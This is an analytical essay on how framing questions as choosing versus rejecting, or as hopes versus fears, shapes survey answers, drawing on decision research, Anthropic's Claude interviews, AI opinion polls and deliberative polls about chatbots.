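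Meloy and Russo similarly found, in *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject*, that people give more weight to differences between two options' features when they are selecting one of two good options or rejecting one of two bad ones. So a landlord whose two cameras both record sound, which his tenants hate, would do better to ask them which one to reject. If both cameras are harmless and the tenants are choosing between a clearer picture and a longer battery life, he should ask which one they want.

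### Why crossing things off leaves a longer list

With more than two options, people can make a shortlist by including the ones they accept or by eliminating the ones they reject. Yaniv and Schul (1997), in *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment*, had people use one of these methods to narrow down the possible answers to questions. In both studies, elimination left significantly more candidates than inclusion and gave higher accuracy.

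Yaniv and Schul explain this with two thresholds. People include an option only if it seems likely enough, and eliminate one only if it seems unlikely enough. Options between the thresholds are therefore left out when people choose what to include, but kept when they choose what to eliminate.

Suppose a tenant considers twelve uses of the hallway footage and privately scores each for acceptability from 0 to 100. She would include anything above 70 and eliminate anything below 30. Four uses score above 70, three score below 30, and five fall in between. The landlord ends up with four permitted uses if he asks which to allow, and nine if he asks which to strike off. Her answers don't contradict each other, because she never expressed a view on the five in between, and the landlord's choice of question determines whether those are permitted.

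A longer list is more accurate in that it is more likely to contain the right answer, but a list of every option would always contain it. Elimination makes people less likely to drop a good option and more likely to keep a bad one. This may suit someone shortlisting applicants for an interview, since the interview will remove the bad ones. It probably doesn't suit someone listing what a camera operator is allowed to do with the footage, because nobody might look at the doubtful uses again.

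Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, extended the work to realistic career decisions, which have no correct answer. They attributed the difference partly to an implied status quo. Options start off the list when people include and on it when they eliminate, and people need a reason to change an option's status. *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making* (1998) also found support for separate thresholds when people narrowed down 24 cars or 32 graduate schools in three stages.

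*Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002) reports that the gap is larger among people who know less about the subject, and links the gap to an old puzzle in opinion polling. In 1940 the pollster Donald Rugg asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. About 62% said the country should not allow them, but only 46% said it should forbid them. On the threshold account, many people found such speeches too objectionable to allow but not objectionable enough to forbid. A pollster asking about an unfamiliar technology should expect many such answers and can find them by asking both questions. Anything people would neither allow nor forbid needs more discussion before it goes into a rule.

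### Best-worst scaling

Some surveys ask people to choose and reject items in the same question. In best-worst scaling, people see a small set of items and pick the best and the worst, or the most and least important. Marley and Louviere (2005), who developed mathematical models of these choices, noted that the method was increasingly favoured over asking people to rank items, rate them or pick only the best.

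Asking people to pick both the most and the least important item in a set reveals more of their ranking than asking only for the most important. Suppose a tenant sees four concerns: keeping visitors private, deterring thieves, tracing parcels and checking on an elderly neighbour. If she picks privacy as the most important and deterring thieves as the least, she has settled five of the six possible comparisons between pairs. Only the order of tracing parcels and checking on the neighbour remains unknown. Her first pick alone would have settled three comparisons. The researcher repeats this with different sets and can score each concern by how often people pick it as most important minus how often they pick it as least important.

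The usual analysis assumes that both picks draw on the same underlying values, with some random error. If item *i* has value *v*ᵢ, the two probabilities are:

P(best = *i*) = exp(*b* · *v*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*b* · *v*ⱼ)

P(worst = *i*) = exp(−*w* · *v*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−*w* · *v*ⱼ)

Each sum runs over all the items *j* in the set. The coefficients *b* and *w* measure how closely the picks follow the values. When a coefficient is 0, people pick at random, and as it grows they make fewer errors. Suppose the four concerns have values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With *b* = 1 and *w* = 1.5, the tenant picks her true favourite as best 64% of the time and her true least favourite as worst 78% of the time.

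Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, found that *b* and *w* differ, though researchers had commonly assumed they were equal. People tend to pick the worst item first and the best one afterwards. The later pick has a larger coefficient, perhaps because one item has already been removed. Apart from this order effect, the coefficients are larger when people name the worst, which Dyachenko and colleagues take to mean that people are surer about what they like least than about what they like most. Order can't explain this difference, because the worst pick usually comes first, which would make its coefficients smaller.

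This is the best experimental evidence here that negative answers are more consistent. But a large coefficient means only that a person's picks across many sets fit one scale of values. The person might still give different answers a month later. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on pairs, where rejections were noisier. One difference is that people in a best-worst survey give both answers about every set, so they are less likely to forget which one they're supposed to give.

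Later researchers have disagreed about whether best and worst picks come from the same source. Guy Hawkins and colleagues, in *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times Are Interchangeable* (2014), found that a single underlying scale could account for both. That is compatible with a difference in certainty, since both picks could reflect the same scale with different precision. Gerzinic, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, in *Estimating decision rule differences between 'best' and 'worst' choices*, investigated whether people maximise their benefit for one pick and minimise their regret for the other. If they did, a survey that pooled the two picks would be combining choices made by different rules.

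Even if worst picks are more certain, they can be less useful. If a tenant names the worst of ten camera policies, the landlord still has nine to choose from, whereas he would know which one to adopt if she named the best. The "worst" item in a set can also be something people want. The tenant who called deterring thieves the least important of her four concerns still wants thieves deterred. So the finding is about rejecting options, and a pollster can't use it to show that people describe their fears more reliably than their hopes.

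### Values that people forget to mention

All these methods start from a list somebody else has written. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) instead had people list their own objectives for an important decision of their own, and later identify which objectives were relevant to them. Across three studies, people left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant.

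*Generating Objectives* reports that people considered the objectives they had missed almost as important as those they had named, and that the same thing happened in a real strategic decision at a high-tech firm. Some people may tick items on a list merely because they sound sensible, which would exaggerate the number of omissions, but this explains less easily why people rated the missed objectives as so important. For a landlord, this means that a concern no tenant mentions may matter about as much as one they all mention.

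Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* recommends several ways to draw out objectives, including writing a wish list and considering problems and shortcomings. Asking what could go wrong might help people remember concerns that they miss when asked what they want. If each question independently uncovered half of a tenant's concerns, the two together would uncover three quarters. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because a tenant who didn't think of parcels when asked what the camera should do may not think of missing parcels when asked what could go wrong.

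Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested several prompts in three experiments. They found two reasons why people omit objectives. Some don't think broadly enough and miss whole categories, while others don't think deeply enough and miss objectives within a category they have already considered. Two prompts worked best. One gave people the names of categories, and the other challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Both produced longer lists without making the objectives any worse.

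Neither of these prompts is about bad outcomes. The experiments show that people can recall forgotten values with help, but not that asking about fears works better than asking about wishes. In the closest comparison, by Janoff-Bulman and colleagues, students wrote more prohibitions than prescriptions, but a longer list of narrow prohibitions may cover less. To test this fairly, researchers could ask one group for benefits and another for harms, then show everyone the same master list and compare the share each group had missed. Until someone does this, the landlord's safest course is to use the prompts that worked, by naming some categories (visitors, deliveries, safety, neighbours) and telling each tenant that most people forget about half of what matters to them.

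### The self that people don't want to be

Research on the self compares fears and hopes more directly. Psychologists had long measured how far people felt from their ideal self to predict how content they were. In *The Undesired Self* (1987), the psychologist Daniel Ogilvie argued that they had neglected the opposite standard, the person one least wants to be.

Ogilvie expected the undesired self to be more concrete than the ideal self, because people build it largely from memories of times when they felt ashamed, frightened or out of control, while the ideal self includes much that they have never experienced. A woman may have only a hazy idea of what it would be like to be wise, but remember exactly how she behaved when she read her sister's diary. Ogilvie asked students to describe their real, ideal and undesired selves and measured the distances between them. Distance from the undesired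 self predicted their satisfaction with life better than closeness to the ideal self did.

A later study by Charles Carver, John Lawrence and Michael Scheier (1999) suggests that the undesired self matters more to some people than to others. They asked students about the selves they feared becoming, hoped to be and felt they ought to be. Closeness to the feared self predicted anxiety and guilt among students who felt relatively close to it, while falling short of the self they ought to be was the better predictor among those who felt far from it. So a feared outcome may be a useful guide mainly for people who think it could happen to them.

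Ogilvie's result fits Jonas's view that people know evil more directly than good, but it doesn't show that the undesired self contains more of what people value. Unhappiness may cause people to see themselves as closer to their undesired selves, rather than result from that closeness. Satisfaction with life is also different from a choice between options. Someone far from her undesired self may be content, but her description of that self wouldn't reveal whether she'd rather spend a free year painting or sailing.

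### Which question did better

The table brings the results together by what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Questions compared | Result | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | Choose or reject one of two (Chandrashekar and colleagues' data) | 61% when choosing, 53% when rejecting | Choosing |
| Consistency across sets | Pick the best or the worst (Dyachenko and colleagues) | People were surer of the worst | Rejecting |
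| Match with views stated earlier | Vote for or against (Su and Shenhav) | 79.0% for, 72.7% against | Choosing |
| Answers given when both options are bad | Vote for or against (Su and Shenhav) | 14.0% for, 74.8% against | Rejecting |
| Answers given when both options are good | Vote for or against (Su and Shenhav) | 94.5% for, 68.4% against | Choosing |
| Right answer still on the list | Include or eliminate (Yaniv and Schul) | More often after eliminating, on a longer list | Eliminating, if a long list is acceptable |
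| Share of one's own values named | Ask for benefits or for harms | Bond and colleagues' most successful prompts asked for neither | Unknown |
| Prediction of life satisfaction | Ideal or undesired self (Ogilvie) | Undesired self was the better predictor | Undesired self |

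## Surveys that ask the same people for hopes and for fears

Ogilvie asked each student to describe both an ideal self and an undesired one. Pollsters have asked far more people similar pairs of questions about their lives, their countries and, more recently, AI. The hopes and fears people state overlap, but each question brings out some things that the other doesn't, so it matters which one a pollster asks.

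### Cantril's hopes and fears

The American psychologist Hadley Cantril wanted to compare people's concerns in rich and poor countries without giving them a list to choose from. For *The Pattern of Human Concerns* (1965), native interviewers spoke face to face with 18,653 adults in 14 countries, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*. *Pattern of Human Concerns Data, 1957-1963* (Cantril, 2006), the archive of his data, reports that the Indian samples included too few women and that the Cuban sample came only from cities.

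*Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) reprints the wording of Cantril's questions. Interviewers first asked, "what are your wishes and hopes for the future?", and told people to imagine that future "in the best possible light". Then, "taking the other side of the picture", they asked about fears and worries and the future in the worst possible light. After each answer they had to add, "Anything else?" The two questions were nearly parallel, but interviewers had three optional follow-ups for hopes and only one for fears. One of the follow-ups for hopes, "What is missing for you to be happy?", is about a lack, so even the question about hopes was partly negative.

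Economic hopes came first in all twelve countries that Easterlin tabulates. Cantril grouped hopes into nine broad categories, and the average number a person mentioned ranged from 1.4 in the Philippines to 3 in Israel. Easterlin adds that fears were also much the same across countries, though health typically ranked higher among fears than among hopes.

The fears Cantril recorded look like mirror images of the hopes partly because of how he sorted them. The World Database of Happiness lists "social injustice" and "no social security" among the categories for fears, and the hopes include social justice and social security. Matching hopes and fears can also come from people who disagree. When people talked about their countries, the hopes included a socialist government and the fears included the country becoming socialist.

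A small study that borrowed Cantril's questions and categories is a better test, because it counts how many people mentioned each thing. Stevens's 1964 master's thesis, *Aspirations of Married Student Husbands and Their Wives*, reports interviews with 100 student couples at Michigan State University, with husband and wife in separate rooms. Husbands named an average of 4.00 hopes and 2.57 fears, and wives 3.93 hopes and 2.36 fears. Everyone named at least one hope, but five husbands and two wives named no fears. The table shows the percentage who mentioned each subject.

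| Subject | Hope: husbands / wives | Matching fear: husbands / wives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of living | 63 / 39 | 43 / 36 |
| A good or a poor job | 48 / 27 | 24 / 24 |
| Success or failure at work | 22 / 17 | 33 / 14 |
| Happy or unhappy family life | 12 / 52 | 17 / 29 |
| Health, or illness and death, in the family | 18 / 27 | 39 / 63 |
| Children's opportunities | 25 / 52 | 12 / 19 |
| Owning a house | 35 / 33 | under 10 |
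| Having children | 25 / 31 | under 10 |
| Leisure and travel | 15 / 14 | under 10 |

Hopes may have outnumbered fears because the question about hopes came first and had more follow-ups. Someone who has just mentioned hoping for a good job may also see no need to mention fearing a bad one. The respondents were also optimistic; none expected to be worse off in ten years. Still, the result goes against Jonas's claim that people know what they don't want sooner than what they want. It also differs from Janoff-Bulman's finding that students wrote more prohibitions than prescriptions, though those students were listing rules of conduct.

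The hopes and fears only partly mirror each other. More than twice as many people feared illness or death in the family as hoped for the family's health, while a third hoped to own a house and hardly anyone feared not owning one. This is plausibly because people hope for what they lack and fear losing what they have. All the couples rented university flats and 53 had no children, but most were young and presumably healthy. If this is right, the reference point influences which values each question brings out. A pollster who asks only about hopes will hear too little about what people already have, and one who asks only about fears will hear too little about what they have never had, as Bloch would have expected.

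### What 80,508 Claude users said

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Later it asked whether AI could develop in any way "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers, recording one main hope for each person but every concern the person had raised.

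| Main hope | % | Concern | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8 | Unreliability | 26.7 |
| Personal transformation | 13.7 | Jobs and the economy | 22.3 |
| Life management | 13.5 | Autonomy and agency | 21.9 |
| Time freedom | 11.1 | Cognitive atrophy (losing the habit of thinking) | 16.3 |
| Financial independence | 9.7 | Governance | 14.7 |
| Societal transformation | 9.4 | Misinformation | 13.6 |
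| Entrepreneurship | 8.7 | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1 |
| Learning and growth | 8.4 | Malicious use | 13.0 |
| Creative expression | 5.6 | Meaning and creativity | 11.7 |
| | | Too many restrictions | 11.7 |
| | | Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2 |
| | | Sycophancy (agreeing too readily) | 10.8 |
| | | Existential risk | 6.7 |

People voiced 2.3 concerns on average. Anthropic's researchers remark that the hopes seemed to come mostly from a few basic desires, for more time, autonomy and personal connection, while the concerns were "more varied and concrete". Several features of the study would have produced that impression anyway, so it is weaker support than it seems for asking about harms and for the view that bad things are more diverse than good ones.

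The most obvious is the sorting, because with one label per person, hopes can't average more than one each. Elsewhere in the study, Anthropic counted five benefits and five matching harms in the same way, by noting everyone who discussed them anywhere in the interview. The average person then raised about 1.5 of the benefits and 1.0 of the harms, a difference in the same direction as in Stevens's interviews. The five pairs are only a selection, so they can't settle which list was longer overall. They do show that the single label left out much of what people said, since learning was the main hope of 8.4% of people but 33% mentioned it as a benefit.

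Concerns look more varied than hopes almost entirely because they were sorted into thirteen categories and hopes into nine. Two people picked at random would have the same main hope about 12% of the time, and two randomly picked mentions of concerns would match about 9% of the time. If all the categories in each set were equally common, those figures would be 11% and 8%. The researchers may have needed more categories for concerns because the concerns really did differ more. However, they put support with mental health, physical health and even romance with an AI into a single category of hopes, personal transformation.

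The interviewer also led people to state their hopes more abstractly. When people said they wanted to be more productive, it asked what they hoped this would make possible, and a wish to automate emails became a wish to spend time with family. If you keep asking people why they want something, their answers will end up at a few basic desires. Similar follow-up questions about concerns might have turned "fake citations" and "deepfakes" into a fear of being deceived.

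The questions also had different subjects. "What would AI do for you?" is about one person's life, while a question about how AI could develop invites people to think about companies, governments and criminals. Governance and malicious use were therefore easy to name as concerns, but a hope for better laws didn't fit the magic wand question as well.

Anthropic acknowledges that order and selection may also have affected the answers. Hopes came first, people may have put in less effort later on, and everyone interviewed was an active user who had found some value in AI. The concern question also referred back to the person's vision, which encourages people to name whatever would spoil it. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that such links ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times across the five pairs, whereas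 the interview's structure should have affected all five about equally. This is a reasonable defence of the links, but it isn't evidence about whether concerns were more varied.

So the remark may be true, but the percentages can't confirm it. They also can't show that hopes come more easily than fears, even though 11% of people had no concern and only 1% had no vision. The vision question, "What would AI do for you?", assumes there is something to name, while the concern question, "Are there any ways…?", can be answered with a no. Cantril's fear question couldn't be answered that way, and only 3.5% of the husbands and wives in Stevens's study named no fears.

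The list of concerns adds information missing from the list of hopes. Surveillance and privacy worried 13.1% of people, but none of the nine hopes mentions privacy, perhaps because people think of it as something they already have. Also, 11.7% complained that AI is too restricted, while 10.8% worried that it is too permissive or agreeable. A developer who heard only one of these complaints could easily make the other problem worse. The hopes are also useful, because a rule writer who read only the concerns would learn little about why someone wants help managing a household or starting a business.

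### Benefits people have had and harms they expect

Anthropic also recorded whether people had themselves experienced or observed what they described, or expected it to happen. The table gives percentages of everyone interviewed.

| Benefit / matching harm | Benefit: experienced / expected | Harm: experienced / expected |
|---|---|---|
| Learning / cognitive atrophy | 30 / 3 | 8 / 9 |
| Better decisions / unreliability | 19 / 3 | 29 / 8 |
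| Emotional support / dependence | 13 / 3 | 5 / 7 |
| Saving time / only seeming to save it | 37 / 13 | 17 / 1 |
| Economic gains / displacement | 19 / 9 | 4 / 14 |

Of those who mentioned learning, 91% had benefited from it in some way, while 46% of those worried about cognitive atrophy had seen it first-hand. The gap was wider between the economic hope and the economic fear. But most people who raised unreliability had experienced it themselves, as had nearly everyone who complained of losing time to AI. Harms that build up slowly are harder to notice than harms that show up during a task, which was the weak point in Jonas's claim that evil forces itself on people's attention.

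This matters to anyone turning the answers into rules. Someone who has caught an AI inventing a source can say what it should have done instead, while someone who expects AI to make people passive may well be right but can offer fewer details.

The figures probably make AI's benefits look more common than they are, because most people who tried Claude and got nothing from it had stopped using it. The harms people report also vary with their occupation. Educators were about two and a half to three times as likely as average to have witnessed cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students, while almost no tradespeople had. People who see a harm in others may be better placed to describe it than those who suffer it.

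### Picking hopes and ticking fears

To hear from people who don't use AI as well, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans online in November and December 2025 for its first Public Record survey. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17. The most common were curing diseases (48%) and helping people with disabilities (36%). For fears, they marked every harm that concerned them on a list of 20 and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which gave 64% for job loss, 56% for becoming unable to think without AI and 52% for misinformation.

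Anthropic warns against comparing the share of Americans who fear losing jobs to AI with the smaller share who named cures as a hope. Respondents could choose only three hopes but could report all their worries, so the format makes fears look more widespread. Each harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents, which, together with the three leading figures, implies that the average respondent was worried about roughly six harms or more.

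Lists also remind people of things they wouldn't have mentioned, as Bond, Carlson and Keeney found with personal objectives. About 25% of the North Americans in the Claude interviews raised jobs and the economy unprompted, compared with the 64% who expressed worry about job loss in the survey. Only 9.4% of interviewees had a main hope for society as a whole, a category that included curing disease, while almost half of the survey's respondents put cures in their top three. The groups differ, and people who use AI daily at work are less worried about jobs (54%) than people who don't use it at all (70%), but even 54% is about twice the share of North American interviewees who raised the subject. A pollster who wants to know what is on people's minds should ask an open question before showing them a list.

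Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. The fear is therefore not a good guide to who relies on AI most. It may still be sound, because it may lead people to use AI less, which is roughly how Jonas thought fear should work. Anthropic also asked only about disruption here, and someone can miss a tool but still be able to think without it.

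### What wording changes in polls about AI

Most opinion polls ask people to weigh their hopes against their fears and give an overall verdict, rather than list each separately. They can show which outweighs the other, but not what people hope for or fear. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys about AI that used different wording. He included only surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

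The gap varied widely. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally both. That is almost six negative answers for each positive one. In March, Quinnipiac University had asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, without offering a middle option. In that survey, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

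Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, so the middle option isn't the only difference between them. A patient can be more concerned than excited about an operation and still expect it to do more good than harm. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University is closer to Quinnipiac's. It also asked about good and harm, but it offered a middle answer. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 9% chose good and nearly 40% chose harm. In Quinnipiac's survey, which had no middle option, the positive share was 25 points higher and the negative share about 16 points higher. The comparison is rough, because the surveys took place about two months apart, one by telephone and the other online. But it suggests that more people in the middle lean towards good than towards harm, and that a middle option therefore makes the public look more one-sided than it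 is.

Changes over time are easier to interpret when the wording stays the same. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows the "more concerned" share at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew described AI a little differently in 2021, but that can't explain the jump between 2022 and 2023.

Roser's title is an overstatement, though, because at least one question has drawn more positive than negative answers. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, secondraven reports asking 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking of. Those who had reasoned from their own daily experience had given nearly the opposite answers from those who had reasoned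 about society. This is one small poll reported in a blog post, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Still, the same split between "me" and "society" separated Anthropic's magic wand question from its question about how AI might develop.

The American result does not hold everywhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

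Wording can also change how much people seem to agree. On Pew's question, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and in the Public Record 67% and 62% were at least somewhat worried about jobs. But when pollsters asked in September 2026 how serious AI's risks are, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans said "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two parties may share many fears and differ mainly in how strongly they hold them. If so, a poll that counts every worry will show more agreement between them than one that counts only the strongest worries.

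## What deliberation does to answers framed as gains or losses

Most people answer opinion polls alone, within minutes, and without hearing opposing views. Question wording might affect their answers less if they first had time to learn about the issue and debate it. Deliberative polls give people that time, and a few experiments have tested directly whether discussion weakens framing effects.

### The steps of a deliberative poll

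The political scientist James Fishkin came up with the deliberative poll in 1988. He wanted to know what the public would think about an issue if it had good conditions for thinking about it, since a single voter has little reason to spend hours weighing trade-offs. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The standard version has six steps:

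1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population, usually a few hundred people.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a survey.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, with moderators who keep their own opinions to themselves.
5. Each group writes questions, and experts who disagree with one another answer them in front of all the groups.
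6. Participants answer the original survey again.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement. Many polls have a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, because people's opinions may change anyway. In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe a European poll with an extra survey on arrival, which helps to separate the effect of what people learned at home from the effect of the meeting.

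Many of these polls now take place online. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a Stanford platform that over 30,000 people have used since 2018. Groups of about 8 to 15 people talk by video while software manages the queue of speakers and nudges quiet participants to speak. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

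### Where a frame can enter

Both surveys use the same questions, so a slanted question can distort both results. Suppose half the tenants would support a hallway camera after careful thought, but a question that mentions theft raises support by 10 percentage points. The first survey shows 60%. If discussion reduces the effect of the wording to 2 points, the second survey shows 52%. The 8-point drop the landlord sees comes only from the weaker effect of the wording. If the effect stays at 10 points, he sees no change and still overestimates support.

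A question can reduce this problem by naming both sides of a trade-off. In one example from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, a 2009 poll across the European Union, participants judged whether to fight climate change by every available means, even at the economy's expense. Agreement rose from 49% to 61%. Because the statement mentions harm to the economy, the result is harder to dismiss as enthusiasm from people who hadn't considered it.

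The briefing can also introduce a frame, even when it gives each side the same space, because the proposal determines which arguments count as "for" and "against". The tenants' loss of privacy is an argument against installing a camera, while the argument against removing one is that nobody will be able to trace a parcel. Both briefings can be balanced and accurate, but each uses the present hallway as the reference point, so tenants consider a different loss in each case.

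Giving each side the same number of arguments doesn't guarantee balance. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people competing frames on political issues. Strong arguments tended to sway people more than weak ones, even when they had seen the weak ones more often. So an adviser checking a briefing for balance should judge how convincing the arguments are as well as count them.

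Finally, organisers have to choose an order for the topics. A group that spends its first hour on data leaks will probably still have leaks in mind when it discusses the benefits of a personalised assistant.

### Talking to people who saw another frame

In 2003, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested the effect of conversation. Participants read a newspaper-style article about campaign finance reform in the United States. One version emphasised the threat to free speech and the other the influence of special interests. Among people who didn't discuss the article, those who read about special interests favoured reform more. The gap remained after people talked in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two versions.

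One article described restricted speech and the other corrupted politics, so this experiment compared two fears rather than a fear and a hope. Druckman's 2004 experiment compared gains and losses more directly, using standard framing problems such as the one about lives saved or lives lost. Some participants saw one description, some also saw the opposite one, and others discussed the problem in groups whose members had seen either the same description or different ones. The framing effects mostly disappeared among people who saw both descriptions or joined a mixed group, but persisted more often in groups where everyone had seen the same description.

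Discussion therefore seems to help mainly by exposing people to the other frame. If so, a pollster may get much of the benefit by showing everyone both versions of the question, which costs far less than a weekend of meetings. A landlord who holds a meeting could ask half his tenants what they'd lose if a camera went up and half what they'd gain, then have the two groups discuss it together. In an ordinary deliberative poll, everyone reads the same briefing. If it were slanted, all the participants would be in something like a same-frame group, and only their own knowledge could correct the slant.

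Talk alone may do little to weaken the effect of a frame. In 1987, Timothy McGuire, Sara Kiesler and Jane Siegel had groups of managers make risky choices, and the groups that met face to face still avoided risks when the choices were framed as gains and took them when they were framed as losses. But when Druckman and Nelson contacted their participants again about ten days later, the effect of the article had faded even without a mixed discussion. The frame would then matter most when pollsters question people right after they read something, as pollsters usually do.

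### Groups that grow more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme, a pattern known as group polarisation. He and two colleagues tested this in Colorado by having liberals from Boulder and, separately, conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Ten tenants who all dislike the camera might likewise leave a meeting disliking it more, even if they learned nothing new about it.

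Deliberative polls try to avoid this by assigning people to groups at random and giving them arguments from both sides. But the wider evidence on deliberation is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers, split roughly evenly between findings of more and less polarisation. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people, reports that these polls can bring people closer on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic ones that are mainly about identity.

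Goyal and colleagues analysed two large online polls that Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran with Stanford. They measured disagreement as the variance of answers on a scale from 0 to 10. In the 2022 poll, about safety and governance in virtual worlds, disagreement rose on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated and on only 2 in the control group. In the 2023 poll, about AI chatbots, disagreement among people who deliberated rose on 4 of 44 questions and fell on the other 40. It also fell on nearly every question in the control group, though typically by less (the median fall in variance was 5.8%, against 9.3% for those who deliberated). Some of the agreement that seems to come from discussion evidently comes from answering the same survey twice.

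They also checked whether participants kept their places relative to one another. If one of two randomly chosen participants in the 2023 poll scored a typical proposal higher than the other in the first survey, their measure implies that the same person still scored it higher in the second survey about 66% of the time after deliberating, and about 69% of the time in the control group. Chance would give 50%. Deliberation therefore changed the participants' order a little, but most of the instability was there without it. The control group's figure is discouraging for anyone who wants consistent answers about an unfamiliar technology, because that group answered identically worded questions both times, with no organised discussion in between.

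What people hear during deliberation also seems to affect their views. In a third poll, about political, climate and economic reforms, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 groups of American students. Members of groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even if they never spoke on the topic themselves. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples to support their points, but there was no clear sign that new points had extra influence. This poll had no control group, and the briefing may have shaped both what people said and what they later thought. If the pattern is causal, a frame that influences a few talkative members can also influence the quiet ones.

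### What moved in a poll about AI chatbots

The 2023 poll also allows a rough comparison of benefits and harms. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent an October weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users. Another 1,108 formed the control group. Participants received arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee vetted the materials.

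The sample was less random than Fishkin's design suggests. YouGov recruited people from panels that anyone can choose to join, then invited only those who expressed interest. About 39% of the people invited to deliberate were in the final sample, compared with 74% of those assigned to the control group. Weighting can correct for age, sex and education, but not fully for people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

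Before and after the weekend, participants also said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots. The table shows the average across the four countries, with each country weighted equally.

| Statement about AI chatbots | Kind | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They save companies time and resources | Benefit | 68 | 73 | +5.0 |
| They help people become more creative | Benefit | 57 | 63 | +6.4 |
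| They will make people feel less lonely | Benefit | 41 | 47 | +6.0 |
| They may misinterpret questions or answer wrongly | Harm | 66 | 68 | +1.4 |
| They raise concerns about privacy and data security | Harm | 65 | 70 | +5.3 |
| They will cost students their ability to think critically | Harm | 63 | 60 | −3.5 |
| They replicate biases in their training data | Harm | 53 | 61 | +7.5 |
| They increase the spread of fake news | Harm | 48 | 46 | −2.1 |

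Agreement with the three benefits rose more than agreement with the five harms, by an average of 5.8 points compared with 1.7. Before the weekend, people agreed slightly more with the harms (59%) than with the benefits (55%). Afterwards, they agreed with both about equally, at 61%. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, by 4.1 to 8.8 points.

The average for harms combines opposite changes. People became more likely to agree about bias and privacy, which follow from how developers build and train chatbots, and less likely to agree about fake news and critical thinking, which are predictions about society. A briefing that explains how chatbots work would naturally produce this pattern. The falls are less certain than the rises, because no fall was statistically significant in any single country, while 7 of the 12 national changes in belief about benefits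 were.

These are before-and-after changes, not adjusted for changes in the control group, so other things could also have moved opinion. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points, so some may have warmed to chatbots by trying one. Participants also became more willing to give an opinion. Goyal and colleagues found that "no opinion" answers to the poll's main questions fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed in the control group. That can raise agreement with a statement even if nobody who already had a view changes their mind.

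The proposals are more useful to someone writing rules. Support for having chatbots use past conversations to improve the user's experience, even if the user isn't informed, fell in all four countries, by 9.3 points on average. Support for allowing the same use if users are informed and can see and delete their chat history rose in all four, by 8.3 points on average, to between 78% and 88%. Participants had become more worried about privacy but also more willing to let a chatbot remember them under those conditions. A survey that recorded only the worry would have seemed to support a ban.

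Participants also moved towards less protection in some cases. The share who wanted a chatbot to disclose with every reply that it is a bot fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. More people in every country preferred a reminder every few questions or a notice when they first register. They still wanted to avoid deception, but apparently decided that constant warnings weren't worth the drawbacks.

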